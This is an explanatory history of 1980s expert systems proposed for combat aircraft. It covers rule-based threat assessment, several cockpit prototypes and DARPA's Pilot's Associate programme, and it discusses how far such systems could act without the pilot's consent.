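# Expert systems in 1980s combat aircraft: machine recommendations on weapons and the pilot's consent

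## What is an expert system, and why did air forces want one in the cockpit?

An expert system is a computer program that applies a specialist's knowledge, written mostly as if-then rules, to the facts of a particular case. Researchers built the early ones for medical diagnosis, chemistry and mineral prospecting. In the 1980s the United States, Britain and France funded versions for combat aircraft. These would assess the threats around the aircraft and recommend a response, such as a turn, a burst of radar jamming or a missile launch, which the pilot could accept or reject. *The Pilot's Associate* (1987) describes the American project of the same name as a network of cooperating expert systems. Britain's project was the Mission Management Aid, and France's was the Electronic Copilot.

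### One pilot, several jobs

The F-16, which entered American service at the end of the 1970s, has a single seat in its standard version. The older F-4 Phantom had two, and the second crew member worked the radar and shared the navigation and the lookout. In a single-seat aircraft the pilot did all of this, choosing which part of the sky the radar searched, picking one return out of several and locking on to it. A radar warning receiver, which detects other radars, showed symbols on a small screen and played tones in the headset, and the pilot had to work out which of them mattered. The pilot also had to set the jammer for the radar it was meant to confuse, and release chaff (strips that give false radar echoes) and flares (which decoy heat-seeking missiles) at the right moment. Meanwhile, controllers on the ground or in other aircraft passed targets by voice or data link, and the pilot had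 to select a weapon, judge the range and fly.

Some larger aircraft carried an electronic warfare officer to manage the defensive equipment. Marsh (1986), in *Guide to Defense and Aerospace Expert Systems*, reports the view of engineers at the firm Advanced Decision Systems that this officer had been coordinating warning receivers, jammers and decoys, which the services had bought separately and which worked more or less independently. Without the officer, the pilot has to coordinate them.

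In 1987 AGARD, NATO's aerospace research advisory group, published *Impact of Future Developments in Electronic Technology on Cockpit Engineering*, which divides the pilot's work in a typical attack on enemy aircraft into 42 tasks: 16 in managing weapons, 11 in controlling the flight path, 10 in communications and command, 3 in dealing with threats and 2 in watching the aircraft's own systems. The number of tasks is a poor measure of effort, and the three threat tasks may have been the hardest. On detecting a threat, the pilot had to choose whether to ignore, avoid, counter, disrupt or destroy it, often in less than a few seconds.

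Faster aircraft and longer-range missiles had left pilots less time for such choices. In the keynote address that opens AGARD's *The Man-Machine Interface in Tactical Aircraft Design and Combat Automation* (1988), Air Vice-Marshal John Walker of the Royal Air Force estimated that two fighters flying head-on closed four miles in a minute in the First World War, ten at the start of the Second and 38 by 1987. A long-range missile could threaten aircraft over nearly 39,000 square kilometres, and Walker expected well over a hundred aircraft in an area that size in the first days of a European war.

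New displays did not obviously help. In *Rules for Fighter Cockpit Automation*, McDaniel observed that the F-4's cockpit looked intimidating because every knob and dial had only one function, but this also meant that the pilot was done after turning the right knob. Later cockpits looked cleaner because they put many functions on a few screens, but the pilot might have to go through several menus to reach one. In *Perspective on Intelligent Avionics*, Jones (1987) drew on field interviews which indicated that pilots spent significant time managing electronics and often had to decide which system to trust with only a rudimentary idea of how it worked.

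One remedy was to bring back the second crew member. According to Australian Aviation, the US Marine Corps pressed for a two-seat F/A-18, arguing that a single pilot would have too much information to absorb in a crowded fight. Walker calculated that a Royal Air Force fleet of 100 two-seat aircraft would need 491 navigators over twenty years, each costing about £1.6 million to train, and that the total extra cost of the second seat would have bought roughly 27 more aircraft at £20 million each. The estimate is rough and comes from an officer making a case, but it explains why a machine that did part of the navigator's work looked attractive.

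Air forces wanted machines to help pilots make decisions as well as to reduce their workload. A 1982 study for the US Air Force, summarised in Hennessy's *Report on USAF Studies Board Workshop on Automation in Combat Aircraft*, found that the workload at times made "intolerable demands" on pilots, and that no aircraft had yet given them effective aids for comparing strategies. Brigadier General Ronald Yates, who managed the F-16 programme, said of the pilot in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Toward the Totally Integrated Airplane* (1984), "He doesn't need any more sensors or switches." Yates thought the pilot needed something to point out which enemy was about to kill him.

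### Facts, rules and a cycle

DARPA, the US defence research agency, launched the Pilot's Associate through a 1983 plan called *Strategic Computing*. The plan ambitiously defined an expert system as any process by which people reason, plan or make decisions, codified as a set of computer rules.

The usual design has three parts. Working memory is a list of what the program currently treats as true. Production rules are if-then statements that add a conclusion or trigger an action when their conditions match facts in that list. An interpreter, usually called the inference engine, runs the rules in a cycle. It finds every rule whose conditions match working memory and, if there are several, chooses one by a fixed policy, such as preferring the rule with the most conditions. It then carries out that rule, which engineers call "firing" it, and adds any new conclusion to working memory, where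 it may satisfy the conditions of other rules. The cycle repeats until no rule matches or the program reaches a stopping point.

Four invented rules are enough to turn a radar warning into a recommendation:

- R1: IF a missile battery's radar is tracking this aircraft, THEN the battery is preparing to fire (certainty 0.8).
- R2: IF the battery is preparing to fire AND the aircraft is within its range, THEN the threat is urgent.
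- R3: IF the threat is urgent, THEN recommend turning away.
- R4: IF the threat is urgent AND chaff remains, THEN recommend releasing chaff and turning hard across the radar's line of sight.

Suppose the warning receiver detects a battery's radar and classifies its signal as tracking, with a certainty of 0.9. The program stops as soon as working memory contains a recommendation, and no rule may fire twice on the same facts.

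| Cycle | Rules that match | Rule that fires | Working memory afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | Radar tracking (0.9); distance to battery 12 km; battery's range 20 km; chaff cartridges 30 |
| 1 | R1 | R1 | The four starting facts; battery preparing to fire (0.72) |
| 2 | R2 | R2 | All of the above; threat urgent (0.72) |
| 3 | R3, R4 | R4 | All of the above; recommendation: chaff and hard turn (0.72) |

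In the third cycle two rules match, and the system applies R4 because it has more conditions. If the battery had been 25 km away, R2 would never have matched and the pilot would have received no advice. That agrees with AGARD, which lists being beyond lethal range as one reason to ignore a threat. But when no advice appears, the pilot cannot tell whether the threat can be ignored or the system lacks a rule for it.

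The example runs from facts towards a conclusion, which is forward chaining. Backward chaining uses the same rules but starts from a possible conclusion, say that chaff is the right response, and looks for a rule that would establish it. R4 would if the threat were urgent, and R2 makes it urgent if the battery is preparing to fire. To apply R1, the program then checks the radar signal. MYCIN, a program for diagnosing infections, worked this way. It asked the doctor for facts as it needed them, and when asked "why?", it could show the rule it was pursuing. Martin (1986), in *An Assessment of Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems Technology*, a survey for the US Air Force, expected pilots and designers to prefer backward chaining because it made such explanations easy. That may not hold for threat warnings. A doctor has time to answer a program's questions, but a missile warning arrives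 unasked, and it is natural to reason forward from it. A forward-chaining program can also explain its conclusion by recording the rules it fired and showing them on request.

### Uncertain evidence

The 0.72 in the table comes from the simplest part of MYCIN's method, which multiplies the certainty of the evidence by the certainty of the rule (0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72). When a rule has several conditions joined by AND, the method uses the lowest of their certainties. The distances in the example count as certain, so R2 passes on 0.72.

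A second piece of evidence for the same conclusion raises the certainty, but never above 1. Suppose another pilot reports activity at the launcher over the data link, and a fifth rule counts this as evidence of 0.5 that the battery is preparing to fire. The combined certainty is 0.72 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.72) = 0.86. The formula treats the two pieces of evidence as independent, so if the other pilot had only passed on the same radar warning, the program would count one observation twice.

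These numbers look like probabilities, but they were mostly an expert's estimates of how strongly one thing suggested another. Martin gave a business rule in which low prices, high sales and poor profits are evidence, at 0.7, that a firm is discounting too much, and thought that "totally analogous" rules could alert a pilot to changes in a threat. The analogy is weaker than Martin thought, because a firm could check its 0.7 against years of accounts, while hardly anyone had comparable records of what a new Soviet missile crew did after its radar began to track. Engineers could use other methods, such as Bayesian probability, fuzzy logic (which allows a statement to be partly true) and Glenn Shafer's theory of evidence (which keeps ignorance separate from doubt), but these also needed somebody to supply the numbers.

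### Getting the rules out of pilots

Specialists in the subject supplied the rules and numbers, and people who called themselves knowledge engineers extracted them. Knowledge engineering began with DENDRAL, a Stanford program that worked out the structure of chemical compounds. According to Martin, getting the chemists' knowledge into it took about 15 person-years. The method was much the same for a cockpit. The engineer asked pilots to talk through engagements, wrote down what they seemed to be doing as rules, ran the rules on test cases, and took the results that looked wrong back to the pilots.

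An expert system could miss much of what human experts knew. Skilled people do many things they cannot put into words, and a pilot can speak from experience only about the fights he has had. Marsh reports that Andrew Cromarty of Advanced Decision Systems thought the main weakness of most expert systems was their narrow knowledge and the way they represented it. Mike McCown of the US Air Force's Rome Air Development Center went further, saying that a program could not handle an input outside its knowledge base, even one similar to a familiar input, until someone gave it instructions for doing so.

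The programs usually ran on Lisp machines, computers built to run the programming language Lisp. Lisp handles lists of symbols such as "radar tracking", whereas languages like FORTRAN were made for arithmetic. A Lisp program can create new facts and rules while running, and the computer checks the type of each item and frees the memory used by items no longer needed. Ordinary computers of the early 1980s did this slowly. Lisp machines, sold by Symbolics and a few other firms, had special hardware for it, and tools that let an engineer stop a program, change a rule and carry on. They were single-user laboratory computers, and support alone for a Symbolics could cost $20,000 to $30,000 a year.

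Expert systems were not yet ready to fly. DARPA estimated that the average system in 1983 had 2,000 rules and fired 50 to 100 rules a second. At that rate, the three firings in the invented example would have taken less than a tenth of a second, but a chain of 300 would have taken three to six seconds, about all the time the pilot had. DARPA estimated that monitoring an aircraft's electrical, hydraulic and power systems alone could take several thousand rules, and that the cockpit programs would have to run perhaps a hundred times faster than existing ones. The whole field was also young. Of 179 expert systems in a 1985 catalogue that Martin tabulated, 82 per cent were research or demonstration prototypes and 5 per cent were on sale.

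### How a rule differs from a release cue

Fighters already carried computers that guided the pilot's actions. During a bombing run, the weapon computer calculated where a bomb released at that instant would land, using the aircraft's speed, height and dive angle, an estimate of the wind, and data on how the bomb fell. A mark on the head-up display, a glass screen in the pilot's line of sight, showed that point, and the pilot released the bomb when the mark lay over the target.

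That is a calculation from physics, and tests on a bombing range can measure its error. R1 cannot be derived from physics, because whether a battery tracking the aircraft is about to fire depends on its crew, their orders and their supply of missiles. The rule instead records what experienced people expect. Both programs always give the same output for the same inputs, but they differ in what can be known about the question, and so in how anyone could show the answer to be wrong.

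DARPA also claimed that users could change an expert system's rules quickly. It gave the example of a radar designed to follow aircraft automatically. The enemy, who owned the same model, sent in four aircraft together and had them split in four directions. The radar jittered around the middle of the group until it had lost them all, and an emergency effort to rewrite the software took several days. Adding a rule might well have been quicker, but someone would still have had to notice the trick and work out the remedy first. By McCown's account, an expert system would have done no better on the day of the attack.

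### Recommending, deciding and acting

Responding to a threat involves recommending a course of action, deciding that the aircraft will take it, and acting on that decision. The pilot and the machine can divide these steps in any combination, so McDaniel asked designers to settle separately who proposes, who consents and who implements.

The same kind of rule can either recommend an action or carry it out. If the last part of R4 were changed from "recommend releasing chaff" to "release chaff" and the program were wired to the dispenser, the program would release the chaff after the same three cycles. Aerospace Manufacturing and Design's *Upgrade helps pilots focus* describes an American electronic warfare controller that can set off chaff and flares without the pilot when it detects an immediate threat. Pilots also share control with computers that are not expert systems. In the automatic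 bombing mode of many fighters, the pilot holds down the release button in advance and the computer picks the instant of release.

McDaniel held that the decision to fire weapons could not be totally automated, and that the pilot had at least to give "informed consent" before an otherwise automatic process went ahead. How much the pilot decides by consenting depends partly on which options the program has already dropped. In the third cycle of the invented example, two responses qualified and the program dropped one, so a pilot shown only "chaff and hard turn" could accept or refuse it but would not see the alternative.

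## What did the first cockpit prototypes do?

In the 1980s, small teams built or sketched expert systems that would each take over one part of the pilot's job. The field's early ambitions were broader. *Integrated Modelling Approaches in Advanced Cockpit Automation* (1983) lists situation assessment, choice of tactics and flight path control as candidates for partial or total automation. Of six documented systems that followed, two handled emergencies, two defended the aircraft with countermeasures, and two advised on manoeuvres. Only one of the six was meant to assign weapons, and it was a concept on paper. None appears to have entered service.

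### Emergency procedures

Emergencies were a natural place to start, because air forces already wrote emergency procedures as checklists and the engineers did not have to guess an enemy's intentions. Texas Instruments' Emergency Procedures Expert System covered loss of the canopy, smoke or fumes in the cockpit, failure of the main generator or the hydraulics, and failure of the shaft between the engine and its accessory gearbox. According to Marsh, a break in that shaft would damage the hydraulics, the generator and the fuel pump, so a pilot might face several warnings with a single cause.

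The prototype ran against a simulation of the aircraft and its controls. In an example Martin takes from a 1984 paper by B. M. Anderson and colleagues, the program could respond to the loss of an F-16's canopy by itself slowing the aircraft to 180 knots, lowering the pilot's seat, setting the breathing oxygen to 100 per cent and, if the fuel state allowed, extending the flaps. A pilot exposed to the wind may be unable to read a checklist or find a switch, so there is a good case for letting the machine act first. Marsh calls the program the forerunner of one that would display recommendations and take control if the pilot was incapacitated. That later program would have had to tell an incapacitated pilot from a busy one. Neither Marsh nor Martin reports how well the prototype performed.

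Systran, a firm in Dayton, Ohio, built the Expert System Pilot Aid for the Air Force under a small-business programme. The program gave advice and left the flying to the pilot. Systran wrote its rules in OPS-5, a production-rule language from Carnegie Mellon University, and ran them on a Symbolics Lisp machine. A second computer simulated a cockpit modelled on the F-16. Qualified F-16 pilots were to talk to the program and hear its answers in their headsets, with a mixer to give its messages priority.

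Systran planned for its program to handle three emergencies: engine failure, landing-gear malfunction and systems failure on take-off. It ran out of time and money before finishing the third. The program detected an engine failure at once but took 30 seconds to recommend the nearest airfield. An F-16 gliding at 200 knots covers about three kilometres in that time and loses height that it cannot regain, so the pilot might no longer be able to reach an airfield that was within range when the engine failed.

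OPS-5 could not handle time or interruptions, which made this kind of problem worse. Richard Feldmann, a Systran research engineer, thought both faults were easy to overcome. He was more concerned about the program's speed and about connecting it to the rest of the aircraft's electronics. He suggested doing the research in an expert-system language and then rewriting the result in a conventional one such as Ada, which the Pentagon preferred. That seems sensible for the airfield problem, since much of it is arithmetic that an ordinary program could do quickly.

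### Countermeasures

Advanced Decision Systems, a Californian firm, built a prototype to coordinate a single-seat fighter's sensors, jammers, chaff and flares. It gathered data from the sensors, recognised threats, reassigned the sensors to suit them and managed the response. Its knowledge came from pilots and electronic warfare specialists. It ran in a simulation, where a user could set up an attack and watch how the program handled it.

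The program was meant to do the work of the missing electronic warfare officer. An officer ordinarily jams without asking the pilot before each burst, so a program that fully replaced the officer would do the same. Marsh does not say whether the pilot would have had to approve the program's responses, or give any figures for how often they were good.

In *An Expert System For Multispectral Threat Assessment And Response*, Steinberg (1987) described a more ambitious scheme. It would estimate each threat's identity, lethality and intent, then predict the time left before events such as tracking, launch and impact. Steinberg represented each engagement as a finite state model, a set of stages with conditions for passing from one to the next. The missile battery in the earlier invented example might pass from searching to tracking, launching and then guiding its missile. Sensors can detect signs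 of each stage.

A response could prevent the next step or force the battery back to a less dangerous stage. For instance, jamming might keep the radar from locking on, while chaff and a hard turn might break a lock it already had. The software would estimate how each possible response affected the aircraft's survival, then coordinate sensors, weapons and countermeasures with the flight plan.

This differs from the invented rule R4, which recommends chaff as soon as a threat is urgent. A program that calculated the missile's remaining flight time could hold the chaff until it would do the most good. But it would have to predict correctly what the missile crew would do next, and when. Steinberg described the concept as an automatic system for managing self-defence, which suggests that it would act on its conclusions as well as present them.

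An earlier proposal, *Expert System Applications to the Cockpit of the ´90s* (Frankovich, Pedersen and Bernsteen, 1986), described a threat expert that would either carry out the best reaction or show the pilot the alternatives, depending on how critical the function, the situation and the reaction were. This is easy enough to apply to flares, since wasting one does little harm. It is harder to apply to weapons, because both the situation and the reaction can be critical. If an enemy aircraft may be about to fire, the pilot has little time to read a list of options, which favours letting the machine act, but firing a missile is also a decision the pilot has strong reason to want to make.

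### Manoeuvres

Helicopter crews flew below treetop height, at about 40 knots, so that the ground would hide them from enemy radars and gunners. Flying that low also put them among trees, towers and wires. NASA's Ames Research Center paid the firm Odetics to find out whether an expert system could help with both dangers. *Threat Expert System Technology Advisor* (Kurrasch and Tripp, 1987) describes the result.

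Before take-off, the crew would load detailed terrain data, the planned and alternate routes, and a list of known threats with each one's type, position, time of last sighting and a measure of confidence. In flight, the program would add reports from the sensors and the data link, and keep checking whether the terrain still hid the helicopter. It would then warn the pilot and recommend evasive action or a switch to an alternate route. It had to assess obstacles and threats together, because climbing over a tower might expose the helicopter to a gunner.

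The pilot would decide using the program's summary, and the program could then carry out the decision by sending commands to the autopilot, the sensors and the weapon controls. This is a larger role than the word "advisor" suggests. The pilot would no longer compare the sensor readings with the intelligence reports, so the decision would depend largely on the program's summary.

Kurrasch and Tripp wanted better advice than even a highly experienced copilot could give, but Odetics built a limited set of rules that worked through a prepared mission on a Symbolics computer. The team had interviewed a NASA test pilot and four helicopter pilots at a Marine Corps air station, and studied manuals and a videotape of a training flight. Kurrasch and Tripp concluded that the results clearly showed an expert system could help significantly.

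The interviews are reasonable evidence that these pilots had too much to do, but the work could not show that the program helped them. Linking it to a flight simulator was still a recommendation for the next phase, so nobody had compared pilots flying with and without its advice. The program might instead have given an overloaded pilot one more thing to attend to. It also could not have done much about wires, which Kurrasch and Tripp considered the most serious obstacle, because no sensor then available could detect them in time.

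Air combat was harder still to put into rules. *ACMS* (Lekey, 1990), a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School in California, describes a tactics advisor built for training on the ground, slightly later than the other prototypes. Lekey, a Navy lieutenant who had trained on the F/A-18, wrote the rules with VP-Expert, a commercial tool for building expert systems, and linked them to a database of enemy fighters. The pilot answered questions about a possible fight, and the program recommended a way to open it. Lekey thought a pilot had to consider, among other things, both sides' aircraft and weapons, their relative speeds, the enemy's formation, the fuel remaining, nearby missile sites and the rules of engagement.

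The fighter pilots Lekey interviewed could say how they would open a fight, but all of them struggled to give a second or third move without knowing in some detail the situation after the first. The right move depended on what the enemy had just done, so the pilots were probably not failing to put their skill into words. An opening is still useful in training, where the pilot can think through several fights in advance. In the air, the program would have had no useful advice after the first turn unless sensors kept it up to date and somebody had written rules for everything that might follow. Lekey warned that the program was only a prototype and "cannot be considered validated".

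### Weapons and permission to act

The six systems differed in whether they handled weapons and in whether they could act without asking the pilot.

| System | Main output | Part played by weapons | Could it act without asking? | How far it got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas Instruments | Emergency procedures | None | Yes, for some steps | Prototype with a simulated aircraft |
| Systran | Diagnosis and emergency airfield | None | No, it gave advice | Demonstration in a cockpit simulator |
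| Advanced Decision Systems | Use of sensors, jammers, chaff and flares | None | Not settled | Prototype with simulated threats |
| Steinberg | Coordinated self-defence | Assigned by the system | Apparently, by design | Concept on paper |
| Odetics for NASA | Warnings, evasion and routes | Planned link to weapon controls | No, the pilot decided first | Demonstration of a prepared mission |
| Naval Postgraduate School | Opening manoeuvre | Considered in choosing the manoeuvre | No, it was a training program | Prototype on the ground |

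Two related Air Force projects came closer to giving a pilot advice on weapons. One was Expert Navigator, which the Analytic Sciences Corporation was evaluating in a detailed F-16 simulation. The program monitored the aircraft's navigation equipment for eight signs of trouble, such as a missed turning point, each of which could set off 30 to 50 rules. If the navigation had deteriorated, the program calculated how accurately the aircraft could deliver its weapons. It measured this accuracy by circular error probable, the radius of a circle around the target within which half the weapons should fall. According to Martin, the program compared that radius with the one needed to destroy the target and ranked the available attacks for the pilot. The program advised on how to attack a target somebody had already chosen, a much easier question than whether to shoot.

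The other was the Threat Expert Analysis System. The Air Force had asked firms for proposals by the time of Marsh's 1986 guide. The system would rank threats and recommend a change of height or direction, chaff or flares, jamming, evasive manoeuvres or the use of weapons. Charles Wagner, the Air Force's contact for the project, said it would not take control of the aircraft. It also had to be able to display the reasons for its decisions.

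Marsh reports that the bidders were told to assume that if the threat was another aircraft, it would attack. This spared the designers from having to infer intent, and it may have been a prudent assumption for a pilot already at war. But a recommendation to fire would then rest partly on hostility that nobody had established, and a display of the program's reasons would help the pilot only if it made that assumption clear.

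Engineers in these years had not agreed on when a system needed the pilot's consent, and they did not always give it less authority when the stakes were higher. The Texas Instruments program could lower a seat and slow an aircraft, and its mistakes would mainly endanger the pilot on board. Steinberg's concept included weapons in an automatic system, while Wagner's project could give advice about weapons but not control them. The proposals that gave systems the most authority over weapons had also been tested the least.

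### Doubts and replies

Some of the sharpest doubts came from people in the business. An official of Advanced Decision Systems complained to Marsh's newsletter that half of the new artificial intelligence companies had no connection to the field except "their ability to spell AI". He said these companies were no good and would damage everyone else's funding.

Michael Crone of Harris Corporation and David Hall of HRB-Singer told a symposium that expert systems could not direct battlefield problems fast enough to keep up with events. They thought this might change, but only after definite advances in artificial intelligence. They also wanted the government to buy such systems in two stages, paying first for a model of the requirements and going no further if the concept failed. Systran's 30 seconds is a good example of their point in a cockpit, though they were discussing the battlefield in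 general.

Captain Gregory Swietek of Air Force Systems Command likewise thought no existing hardware could run the software in real time. He expected a suitable computer in perhaps two or three years, but engineers would then have to make it small and robust enough for military use. Feldmann was more hopeful and saw "no brick walls", though he could not say whether expert systems for aircraft were five years away or ten.

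Expert systems were also hard to test, and neither faster computers nor rewriting the rules in Ada would have solved that. AGARD's *Knowledge Based Concepts and Artificial Intelligence* (1987) summarises a lecture by H. L. Jones, who had co-written a paper on Expert Navigator. Jones argued that engineers could not test an expert system as completely as they would want to test software on which a flight or mission depended, because it could jump to a conclusion much as a person might. They also could not tell when they had collected enough rules. An engineer can check any particular case, but several hundred rules can combine in far more ways than anyone can try.

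Robert McArthur of the consulting firm Arthur D. Little feared that people would expect expert systems to think for them, stop exercising their own judgement and so lose their expertise. He was voicing a concern about workers in general, not reporting an experiment, but it applies directly to a pilot who is supposed to check the machine. If pilots stop practising threat assessment because the computer does it, they become less able to tell when the computer is wrong.

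The builders had partial answers to McArthur's worry. Swietek said that the Air Force was not trying to remove the pilot from the cockpit and did not expect artificial intelligence ever to handle every situation a pilot might meet. Andrew Cromarty of Advanced Decision Systems expected full automation to be necessary where there was too much information for people to sort through, but thought that people would keep the critical strategic decisions and that progress would be slow enough for public policy to adjust. Neither answer fully resolves the worry, because a pilot can stay in the cockpit and keep the authority to decide while doing less and less of the judging. Displaying the program's reasons is a better answer, if the pilot has time to read them.

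### Simulators, aircraft and service

None of the six systems is known to have flown. Systran had no plans to test its program in an aircraft, and Odetics had reached only the first phase of a plan that was to end in flight tests. NASA's Ames and Dryden centres were working on a separate program of about 1,000 rules to monitor a research aircraft's flight controls. They intended to try it with a pilot in a simulator, then as an assistant to a flight engineer, and finally with a radio link to the aircraft. Victoria Regenie, who described the project for NASA, did not yet know how much memory it would need, and said the team just kept adding things and hoped it would work.

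Marsh describes one related system that had reached a combat aircraft, a voice command system from the French firm Crouzet. It could recognise just over 30 words and was being evaluated in a Mirage 3R and in a simulator. It let the pilot give the aircraft spoken orders, but did not judge threats or recommend anything.

Expert systems were also finding users on the ground in the same years. The National Security Agency was distributing one to its intelligence analysts, and the Navy had successfully tested another at its Pacific Fleet headquarters for reassigning ships when some became unavailable. These jobs were less hurried than a pilot's, and the computer didn't have to fit in an aircraft. In late 1985 an Army general still said of artificial intelligence, "It hasn't done anything for us yet." The cockpit prototypes had at least shown the Air Force what was missing, and it planned to use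 the lessons from Systran's demonstration and Expert Navigator in the much larger Pilot's Associate.

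## How did the Pilot's Associate begin, what did it demonstrate, and why did it end?

The Pilot's Associate grew out of a disagreement over how to persuade Congress to pay for computer research. Robert Kahn ran DARPA's Information Processing Techniques Office, which had funded computer scientists since the 1960s. In the early 1980s he wanted a much larger programme to build a "technology base" of faster chips, computers with many processors working in parallel, and software that could interpret images, understand speech and reason. Kahn expected military uses to emerge once the technology existed. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, did not think politicians would pay for a technology base, because the phrase meant little to anyone outside computing.

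Cooper therefore built the 1983 Strategic Computing plan around three systems that officers and politicians could picture. An Autonomous Land Vehicle would scout for the Army, a battle management system would help naval commanders plan, and the Pilot's Associate would help Air Force pilots. In their history *Strategic Computing*, Roland and Shiman (2002) attribute the choice partly to the need to win the armed services' support. The three systems also gave DARPA target dates and milestones to show Congress.

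Kahn resisted but eventually gave way. According to the Good Science Project, whose account of these projects draws on Roland and Shiman, he thought it was rather foolish to promise particular systems when nobody could predict which research would succeed. He also felt that Cooper was making DARPA work like NASA, which pursued one difficult goal at a time, whereas his own office had developed technology that could serve many purposes.

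Cooper's approach brought in money, though less than he had hoped. In November 1985 the Los Angeles Times (1985) described Strategic Computing as a five-year programme worth $600 million. DARPA had planned to spend $95 million in 1985 and $150 million in 1986, but it spent $68.2 million in 1985, largely because some of the work moved to the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile defence programme.

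Because working systems had been promised, the applications also had to start at about the same time as the research they depended on. The Pilot's Associate needed a much faster computer that would fit in a cockpit and software that could recognise at least about 50 spoken words over the noise, but neither existed. If the research came late, the contractors would have to build with whatever they could buy.

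The land vehicle shows how demonstration deadlines affected a project. DARPA added a demonstration in May 1985, six months before the first one it had planned, in which the vehicle had to drive itself along a kilometre of road. Martin Marietta, the contractor, could not risk using experimental parts, so it bought most of the parts off the shelf. It later used a road-following method that assumed the ground was flat, which was inaccurate but quick. University researchers who had hoped to try their own methods on the vehicle found that the company was usually too busy preparing for the next demonstration. The Pilot's Associate attracted less publicity, but it too had to impress its sponsors on fixed dates.

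### From a vague plan to two contracts

The 1983 plan described the Pilot's Associate only in vague terms. DARPA commissioned studies from Perceptronics and other companies, which settled on five cooperating expert systems. Air Force scientists and engineers at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio then did most of the planning, with help from a board of artificial intelligence researchers and a task force of experienced aircrew.

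One Air Force scientist later recalled that the statement of work had become "an almost philosophical document", with no detailed requirements for what the system should do or how well. He thought this helped the programme because the contractors could change direction as they learned. This is a reasonable way to buy research, but it left no fixed standard for judging whether the finished system worked, which became a problem when engineers had to consider how to check it.

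The loose beginning also explains why sources give different start dates. Wright Laboratory's workshop proceedings, *The Human-Electronic Crew* (1992), date the programme's establishment to 1985. Cox's *A UAV Pilot's Associate* (2009) dates the programme from 1986 to 1992. Both start dates fit Roland and Shiman's chronology, in which the Air Force was preparing its description of the system during 1985 and the government chose the contractors in February 1986. The later date is better for the start of full-scale development.

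The government chose two teams. Lockheed-Georgia led eight companies and universities and received $13.2 million for a system to help with air-to-air combat. McDonnell Aircraft led a team of three companies and received $8.8 million for one to help with attacks on ground targets. In *Artificial Intelligence Became Reality*, David S. (2013), an engineer at Lockheed's plant in Marietta, Georgia, recalled that specialists in expert systems and user interfaces met with staff from Skunk Works, Lockheed's advanced aircraft group, at the first meeting about the bid.

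Each company also paid half the cost of its own work. If the two awards were the government's half, which seems the likelier reading, the whole effort cost about $44 million. Both companies were competing for the Advanced Tactical Fighter, the Air Force's next combat aircraft, and expected the Pilot's Associate to give them an advantage. Air & Space Forces Magazine lists Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas among seven firms that already had contracts for conceptual designs of the fighter. The competition also gave them a strong incentive to make the demonstrations look good, since the Air Force would both judge the software and choose the fighter.

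### Five modules and their disagreements

Banks and Lizza (1991), in *Pilot's Associate*, describe a system with two modules that assessed, two that planned and one that dealt with the pilot. Captain Sheila Banks was the Air Force's chief engineer on the programme, and Major Carl Lizza managed it. The modules worked as follows:

- Situation assessment determined what was happening outside the aircraft.
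- System status determined the condition of the aircraft's own equipment.
- The tactics planner responded to immediate threats.
- The mission planner worked out how those threats affected the plan the pilot had been briefed on before take-off, and revised it.
- The pilot-vehicle interface connected the pilot to the other four.

*Pilot's Associate: An Evolving Philosophy*, a paper by Lizza and three colleagues in the workshop proceedings, adds a sixth part, an executive that coordinated the other five.

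Most of these jobs resemble those of the earlier prototypes, each of which had handled one part of the pilot's work. The new difficulty was coordinating the parts. The Good Science Project reports that each expert system followed its own objective, so the pilot sometimes got conflicting advice. In such a case, the tactics planner might recommend a hard turn to escape a missile while the mission planner recommended saving fuel. Lockheed's team developed the plan and goal graph, a network linking the pilot's actions to plans and goals, to help the system infer what the pilot wanted and give consistent advice. The Good Science Project counts this among the programme's useful results.

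### March 1988

Both teams spent the autumn of 1987 preparing for what Roland and Shiman call their first "make-or-break demonstration". Lockheed held its demonstration in a cockpit simulation in March 1988. The system found and dealt with a stuck fuel valve, replanned the mission when the situation changed, advised the pilot on evasive action and deployed flares. The computers, of a type built for Lisp and similar languages, took 180 minutes to work through a mission that would have lasted 30 minutes in the air.

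This was evidently the event that Lizza and colleagues call Demonstration 2. They considered the mission realistic but narrow, without the usual range of events. The team had selected events to show the variety of things the system could do, not necessarily how well it could do them. The demonstration therefore served its purpose of showing that several expert systems could work together on one mission, but it was poor evidence of how they would perform in a fight where the team did not choose the events.

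The slow speed also limited what the demonstration could show. A simulation can pause while the software catches up, but in a real fight, advice that should have taken five seconds would have arrived after thirty, as late as Systran's airfield advice. A pilot experiences a mission differently at one-sixth of its normal speed, so it would have been difficult to tell whether the advice helped or distracted.

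The Air Force was pleased, and the programme's managers did not think the system was behind schedule. Much of the software had not run on the fastest machines available, and early planning documents had assumed parallel computers would be ready for it by around 1990. According to the Good Science Project, the Air Force now hoped to have a system in aircraft helping to fly missions within three years.

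### November 1989

The next demonstration, in November 1989, used a more complicated mission and modules with more knowledge. Lockheed's system had to reason from less perfect sensor data. The team had rewritten some programs in faster languages and moved some of the expert systems to faster machines. The demonstration also included a medium-fidelity cockpit simulator and a planning tool that let pilots choose before a flight which tasks to leave to the system.

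The system still ran about six times slower than real time. The harder mission and the extra knowledge had apparently offset the speed gained from faster languages and machines. This was a worse sign than the same figure in 1988, because a useful system would need even more knowledge.

Lizza and colleagues mention in passing that both demonstrations "required little pilot action to accomplish difficult missions". This led them to ask whether such an aircraft needed a pilot at all. They concluded that it generally did, partly because sensors and the software that interpreted their data were not good enough for the machine to manage alone. If the pilot had little to do, we can learn little about human approval from the demonstrations, because they mainly tested whether the software could produce a workable plan and hardly tested whether a pilot could spot a bad one.

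Some early studies and people who had seen the system did suggest that it would help. The functions that Lizza and colleagues considered most promising included working out how an equipment failure would affect the mission, estimating the danger from enemy aircraft and ground defences, replanning routes, coordinating tactics between aircraft and helping a scattered formation to rejoin. Their list does not include choosing a weapon. They expected the system to free the pilot to concentrate on flying and using the weapons. A British Tornado pilot came to the 1990 workshop as a sceptic but was won over by the prospect that such a system might guide him home when he was short of fuel after an attack.

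None of this compared pilots flying with and without the system. Lizza and colleagues acknowledged that experimental validation would have to wait for Demonstration 4, the last event of a second phase that began in early 1990. A pilot was to carry out a full mission in real time, with the system running on processors of the kind used in aircraft. The contractors were to test the system in several fighter scenarios and measure how useful it was.

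The outcome of that plan is much less clear. Lizza and colleagues wrote before the demonstration, and the Good Science Project's later account gives no result for it. The strongest evidence for the Pilot's Associate as an aid to pilots therefore remains the opinions of people who had worked on it or watched it. These accounts also contain little about McDonnell's system. Lizza and colleagues took their examples from Lockheed's version, and Banks and Lizza concentrated on air-to-air combat.

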